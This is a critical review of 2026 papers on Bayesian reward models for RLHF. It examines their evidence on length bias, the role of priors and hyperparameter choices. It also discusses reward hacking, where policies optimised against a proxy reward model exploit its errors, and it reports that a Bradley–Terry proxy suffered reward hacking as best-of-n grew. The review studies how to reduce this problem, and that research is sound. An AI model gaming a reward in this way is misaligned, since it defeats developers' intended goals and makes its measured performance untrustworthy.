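Some Bayesian reward models improve on their baselines without any uncertainty penalty. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, represent each answer by 1,024 non-negative activations. The score is a weighted sum of these activations, with non-negative weights shared across answers. A prior on the activations and weights is meant to keep most of them near zero, so that the model ignores incidental features such as length. Variational inference approximates the posterior during training.

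Duan and colleagues trained proxy reward models from two 2-billion-parameter language models on 40,000 comparisons. They ran best-of-n on 1,000 prompts, with n up to 405, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 5 nats. With the newer language model, the gold reward was highest for their proxy and lowest for an ordinary Bradley–Terry proxy. They report that the Bradley–Terry proxy suffered from reward hacking as n increased. Their score formula does not penalise uncertainty, so the improvement came from the scores themselves.

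The choice of gold model limits what the experiment can show. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on data from Unified-Feedback, the collection that also supplied the proxies' training comparisons. If the raters in that collection tended to favour long answers, the gold model probably learned to favour them too, and the experiment would not detect the resulting errors.

Duan and colleagues tested length bias more directly, using pairs in which the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and score was 0.49 for the ordinary model and 0.12 for theirs. This suggests that a model's structure can reduce a bias that no choice of α would remove, such as the one in the earlier example where the score was a linear function of length.

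However, the Bayesian prior may not be the cause. Duan and colleagues multiply the prior's terms in the loss by a coefficient η, which they set to 10⁻⁵. Each answer has its own activations, and exact Bayesian inference would give their prior at least thousands of times more weight. The results also barely depend on η:

| Reward model | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 64.5% |
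| Mean of three Bradley–Terry models | 65.2% |
| Non-negative model, η = 10⁻⁵ | 72.5% |
| Non-negative model, η = 10⁻⁶ | 72.7% |

Making the prior ten times weaker left the 8-point gain intact. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from the non-negative structure, the random sampling during training, or the learning rate, which was five times higher for the new model than for the baselines. The higher learning rate could also explain why the new model learned faster. Training an ordinary model at the same learning rate would help show how much the learning rate contributes.

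Duan and colleagues report that their model did particularly well with few comparisons. Trained on 1,000, it matched the RewardBench accuracy of an ordinary model trained on 20,000. A prior should help most when there are few comparisons, but the same alternative explanations apply here too.

They also trained two 8-billion-parameter policies by reinforcement learning against a larger version of the reward model and tested them on eight benchmarks. The paper reports average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 percentage points over the untrained policies. But its averages for the untrained policies do not match their results on the individual benchmarks, which imply gains of 7.5 and 0.2 points.

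For the first policy, much of the gain comes from a trivia benchmark, where accuracy rose from 33% to 72%. Preference training is unlikely to have taught the policy that many facts, so the rise more plausibly comes from a change in how it formats answers. Without that benchmark, the gain is 2.9 points. For the second policy, four of the five competing reward methods had higher averages with that benchmark excluded.

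Two human experts also preferred the first policy's answers to the untrained policy's in 51% of judgements and the reverse in 31%, with the rest tied. This shows that training against the reward model was useful, but not that an ordinary reward model would have done worse, because the experts did not compare the two.

### An ablation that isolates the prior

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) provides a cleaner test of a prior. Its reward model takes example comparisons as input before scoring a new pair of answers, so a developer can change the preferences it applies without retraining. For each pair, the model predicts a probability μ that the first answer is better and a concentration τ, which acts like the number of choices behind that probability. Together, μ and τ define a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for an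 unknown probability.

The prior is uniform, so before seeing any evidence every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. With N example comparisons, the loss charges λ/N for each nat of divergence from this prior. For a network flexible enough to fit every training pair, the best values follow from the formula that Hong and colleagues prove:

μ = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ), and τ = 2 + N/λ.

The gap between the two answers' scores is the log odds of μ, or log(1 + N/λ). At λ = 0.1, this is 2.4 for one example and 5.1 for 16. In an ordinary Bradley–Terry model that ranks every training pair correctly, the gaps keep growing without limit during training.

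The formula limits the score gaps on training pairs, but an optimised policy produces new answers, and the gaps between those can be of any size. Hong and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that the result guarantees prevention of over-optimisation. The limit regularises the mean, much as label smoothing does by training the model to predict slightly less than 100% for the answer that raters preferred.

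With eight examples, the formula for τ gives a best value of 82 at λ = 0.1 and 18 at λ = 0.5, whatever the examples contain. At the training optimum, the developer's choice of λ therefore determines how confident the model is. Its uncertainty estimates are only as good as that choice, which Hong and colleagues made by comparing a few values.

An ablation separates the effect of the prior from that of the rest of the method. The researchers reversed the labels on some of the examples and checked whether the model followed the reversed preference as often as the labels were reversed. For models based on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, the table gives the average difference between these two percentages as a fraction, where lower is better.

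| Training method | 4 examples | 16 examples | 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry with examples | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Beta distribution, no prior | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Beta distribution, prior of fixed strength | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Beta distribution, prior weakens with more examples | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

Predicting a whole distribution made little difference by itself. Adding the prior roughly halved the error when there were 16 or more examples. This is good evidence that regularising towards a prior can improve a reward model's predictions. It concerns how the model responds to examples, and doesn't show whether its scores stay reliable under optimisation.

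Hong and colleagues did train policies in a separate experiment. They used reinforcement learning to teach mathematics to a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and gave their reward model eight pairs of correct and incorrect solutions as examples. The best accuracy on a 500-problem test was:

| Source of the reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 37.2% |
| Checking the final answer | 50.4% |
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry model | 51.4% |
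| Beta model, λ = 0.5 | 50.2% |
| Beta model, λ = 0.1 | 53.8% |

Whether the Bayesian model beat the ordinary one depended on the strength of the prior. But the results for the two values of λ differ by only 18 problems, which could be due to chance. The Bradley–Terry model also used a different, larger base model. These accuracies are the highest each policy reached, so they do not show whether accuracy fell later, as a test of over-optimisation would need to.

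The reward in this experiment multiplied an answer's score by a measure of confidence. This reward is not pessimistic, because lower confidence moves a negative score closer to zero and so raises the reward for a bad answer. The result also depends on where zero lies on the scale, which comparisons between answers cannot determine.

### How the studies set their hyperparameters

All five studies in the table use a single value for each regularisation hyperparameter. The second column gives the strongest optimisation in each study.

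| Study | Strongest optimisation | Settings | How the researchers chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Best-of-12,500 | Prior precision α, penalty k | One α, several values of k |
| *RewardUQ* | None | Penalty on the last layer | Grid search on validation data |
| Duan and colleagues | Best-of-405, reinforcement learning | Priors on activations and weights, coefficient η | Fixed priors, η from a sweep on the evaluation data |
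| Hong and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Uniform prior, coefficient λ | Fixed prior, λ from a sweep |
| Qiao and colleagues | Best-of-16 | Scale of the random networks, β₁ and β₂ | One value of each |

The sweeps over η and λ are the closest these studies come to testing sensitivity to the strength of a prior, and their results differ. Accuracy hardly changed when Duan and colleagues made their prior ten times weaker, while a fivefold change in λ may have affected Hong and colleagues' policies. Neither study plots the gold reward against optimisation pressure at each setting, so it is impossible to tell whether uncertainty about the setting is large enough to be worth averaging over.

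The same comparison seems to be missing in robotics, where researchers fit Gaussian processes to people's choices between robot movements. Those models have few hyperparameters and small data sets, so averaging over the hyperparameters would be much easier than in a language model. The nearest evidence comes from outside reward learning. Filippone and Girolami compared the two treatments on binary labels with Gaussian processes, and Kuśmierczyk and colleagues compared several single values of the prior precision in a language model. Neither team optimised outputs against the resulting scores.
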